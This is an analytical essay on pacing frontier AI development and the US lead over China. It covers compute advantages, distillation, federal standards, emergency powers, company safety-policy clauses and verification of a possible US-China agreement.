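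Waiting to use a new model would delay research by less than the length of the wait, because researchers could keep using the previous model. If the new model made research 20% faster than the old one did, a 90-day wait would set research back by 15 days, and a 14-day wait would set it back by a little over two.

Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial". Google had released four frontier models since mid-October, Freedom Bunker reports, so the immediate competitive risk to Anthropic came from Google, another California company, rather than from China.

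### How large a lead is enough?

Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead America would have to be before it could accept limits on the speed of AI development. Several had told her that export controls should come first, but nobody had a clear answer. She infers from American policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". She warns that without a number, "get ahead first" becomes a permanent argument against such limits, because any lead could be larger.

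A usable threshold would depend on the rule. One way to set it is to add the lead that the rule would cost before its next review, the time officials would need to notice a problem and change course, and the uncertainty in the measurement. Suppose officials review the rule every year, need three months to react and allow two months for measurement error. If Chinese developers keep moving at a constant speed, the required leads are:

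| Rule | Lead lost before the review | Lead required |
|---|---|---|
| Slows research by 5% | 0.6 months | 5.6 months |
| Slows research by 25% | 3 months | 8 months |
| Stops research for a year | 12 months | 17 months |

The lead has averaged about seven months since 2023 on Epoch AI's index, which would be enough for the first and mildest rule but not the others. Keeping six months in reserve for the most dangerous stage of development would raise the lead needed for that rule to 11.6 months. Much of the disagreement is probably about that reserve, which depends on what people fear a Chinese lead would bring.

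*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks which capabilities a country should lead in, and for how long. Anyone setting a threshold for the lead has to answer both questions in advance. Chinese models have recently been closer to US models in cyber ability than in general ability, so the same country could meet or miss the threshold depending on which ability is tested.

CAISI could measure America's lead, but it is part of the US government, which has an interest in the result. Requiring CAISI and UK AISI to agree would help, especially if both used unpublished tests. They would also need to average the lead over a long period, because it can change within months. On Epoch AI's index, America's lead would have fallen short of a five-month threshold when Kimi K3 came out in July, but passed it by September.

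An American developer that wanted lighter rules could also make the American lead look smaller by holding back its best model. Evaluators inside American companies could partly fix this problem by reporting when a model was finished, but nobody has comparable access to Chinese developers.

### Widening the lead first

A wider lead would give American developers more time to spend on safety. Tarun Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the Senate, said that of the factors governments can control, access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools affects the lead most.

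The leading American AI developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, ChinaTalk reports. The institute thinks Chinese developers recover about half of that lead through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones.

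These figures allow a rough estimate of how much computing power American developers could give up. A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 3.25 months if all four are worth the same amount of time.

| Change | American advantage in computing power | Lead without distillation | Lead if distillation recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months |
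| American developers give up half | 8 to 1 | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| American developers give up three-quarters | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |
| Chinese developers lose half | 32 to 1 | 16.3 months | 8.1 months |

If American companies completely stopped Chinese developers from distilling their models, they could give up three-quarters of their computing power and still be 6.5 months ahead. That would be a far larger slowdown than any bill would cause, short of an outright halt. But the calculation relies on scarce evidence about distillation, and Chinese developers have other ways to keep up, such as buying training data once it is a few months old and cheaper.

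AI developers are also unlikely to stop distillation completely. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Even if a company hides its model's reasoning, Chinese developers can still learn from how the model edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer, and coding is the skill most useful for speeding up AI research.

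Another objection is that chip controls can delay a rival without making it more cautious. The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of a two-country race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from technology. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. According to the newspaper, the follower stops sprinting if its fear of a catastrophe grows, but not if its chip supply falls. Real developers can't sprint very far without chips, so controls may still slow them down. But controls also give Beijing a reason to treat American talk of safety as an attempt to contain China.

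Delaying the release of finished models would hurt the lead less than cutting research. If American companies kept each model private for an extra six months, Chinese companies would wait about six months longer to learn from it. ChinaTalk concludes that such delays would probably preserve the true gap and might widen it. mtslive, in *America First*, makes a similar argument but calls it speculation. A delay gives testers time to find dangerous abilities before the public gets them, but it wouldn't slow the growth of those abilities inside the company.

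### A federal floor

Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A federal minimum safety standard would keep a careful developer from losing customers to the others. It would also avoid the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying a law instead of agreeing among themselves to slow down.

Amodei wants federal law to be "primarily" a floor that lets states go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the law. The blogger thezvi supports both positions in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

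A federal floor does not limit the total burden on companies, which is a drawback for someone worried about China. If California added a 90-day wait of its own, every company that wanted to sell there might have to observe it. Congress could let states add reporting duties and penalties but allow only the federal government to impose waiting periods and halts. That would limit how much any state could slow frontier AI development while leaving states most of the powers they have used so far.

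Thezvi's main worry is that a company that doesn't care about safety could write a risk report that satisfies the law without changing anything it does. Even Anthropic has written a compliance framework for California's SB 53 that is separate from its own safety policy. A weak minimum standard would do little to reduce the country's lead or improve safety.

### Emergency powers over dangerous models

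A government with the power to stop a dangerous model doesn't need to slow down safe ones, so the country loses some of its lead only when officials use that power.

The Trump administration has already done something similar. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went offline within three days of its release. The Bureau of Industry and Security had sent the company a private letter restricting foreign access to the model, as ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* recounts. Amazon's chief executive had telephoned the administration with a worry that users could get around the model's safeguards, and this apparently prompted the restriction.

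The case shows that the federal government can act within days, even under an administration that opposes most AI rules. But the government did not publish the letter, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the danger justified it, and a company might suspect that a rival or an unfriendly official was behind such an order. Anthropic's draft bill would require the government to convince a judge, which would reduce that risk but take longer.

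The letter also controlled access to the model from abroad and by foreign nationals, which would do nothing about a system that misbehaved inside its developer's own computers. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would cover internal use. But no American order can recall a Chinese open-weight model, so emergency powers protect the public only while the United States keeps its lead.

### Rules that relax when a rival catches up

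A law could require precautions only while American developers were comfortably ahead. That would address the fear that a rule would bind America while a reckless competitor overtook it. The leading companies have already written similar conditions into their own policies.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company handles dangerous models. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In Part 2 of his essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find that out.

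The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company loosen its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that loosening wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face break-in, so this clause may not last.

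American companies, as well as Chinese ones, could trigger either condition. A careless release by another American company could lead OpenAI to loosen its safeguards, and competition from OpenAI could keep Anthropic from pausing. If several companies adopt such clauses, one company that takes fewer precautions could release the others from theirs. A national law could prevent this by allowing such exceptions only in response to foreign rivals.

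A safety law that loosened as a country's lead shrank would relax at a bad time. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, a leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks, so the law would permit what competition already encourages. It would do more good if only the duties that cause the most delay, such as long waiting periods, lapsed when a rival caught up, while requirements for incident reports, security and tests for dangerous abilities stayed in force.

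Anthropic's delay in November shows that a company can be more cautious than its policy requires. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if the safety work wasn't ready by January. But a company can reverse a voluntary decision at any time, and Anthropic had just become answerable to public shareholders.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

An agreement with China would remove the limit that Amodei describes, because neither country would have to fear slowing down alone. Many people who build AI want at least the option to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of frontier developers, received more than 1,300 signatures, according to oliviahelens, a blogger who works at the Institute for Progress. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

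The letter calls for the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Someone who opposes slowing down today could sign it, because it doesn't demand that anybody use that capacity yet. The signatures show that concern is common inside AI companies, but AI engineers have no special knowledge of whether Beijing would keep an agreement.

The United States and China have started talking about AI. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York for about eight hours, and the Americans proposed that each country notify the other of incidents such as security threats, as Gulf News' *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* reports. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to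 Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi agreed on this alert system at the White House later that week.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of them. Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that the next round was due in Shenzhen, around a summit on 18 and 19 November. Just before that round, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

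These plans fall well short of pacing. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, had urged the governments to use the September meeting to begin discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development, though it didn't expect a treaty. An alert channel could still help make a later agreement possible. If a follower slows down when it fears catastrophe more, as the Leuven model predicts, telling Beijing about American accidents might do more to bring about an agreement than another chip rule would. Holding the talks alongside trade negotiations is risky, because either side could try to bargain over the export controls that Amodei's plan depends on.

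### What an agreement would have to verify

Amodei compares his proposed speed limit on self-improving AI to SALT, the Cold War talks in which Washington and Moscow capped their missiles. The New Indian Express points out that satellites could count missiles, but a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. The newspaper prefers a comparison to the 1963 test ban, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them.

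By that logic, limits would be easiest to check if they applied to things inspectors can count, such as chips, data centers and electricity. A cap on the computing power used in one training run would also require records of what the chips were doing, and a developer might get around the cap with better algorithms. Amodei concedes that companies could game limits on inputs. To enforce a speed limit directly, inspectors would have to see how researchers use AI inside the companies, and they could learn valuable secrets.

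Thezvi reports that American AI companies have let in evaluators they chose themselves but haven't delivered the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. The companies would presumably show a Chinese inspector much less. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI could eventually help monitor arms control agreements, but both countries would then have to trust the AI.

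Sceptics think Beijing would either refuse to sign an agreement or sign one and cheat. The country that is behind has more to gain from a pause by the leader than the leader does, monitors would have to watch dozens of Chinese companies, and the Chinese government is secretive. Its foreign ministry responded to Amodei's essay by telling people to drop "fear-mongering and confrontation". In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Elliot Leavy (2026) agrees with Trump that whoever wins AI wins.

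A lead reduces the damage that cheating could do. If American developers were seven months ahead and stopped completely, and inspectors needed three months to discover that Chinese developers had continued at full speed, America would still be four months ahead. This is the best argument for the order Amodei proposes. The lead has to be longer than the time needed to catch a violation and respond to it. An agreement that inspectors could check quickly would need a smaller lead, so better verification and tighter chip controls are partly substitutes.

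China's actions may soon provide better evidence than its statements of whether it would agree to limit dangerous AI capabilities. Tang Jie of Z.ai said in June that China would have a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos before the end of 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Mythos alarmed the White House, which responded by informally vetting frontier models. An agreement will look more realistic if Beijing restricts a Chinese equivalent because of what it could do to computer networks, but sceptics will have a stronger case if Beijing lets the developer publish the weights.
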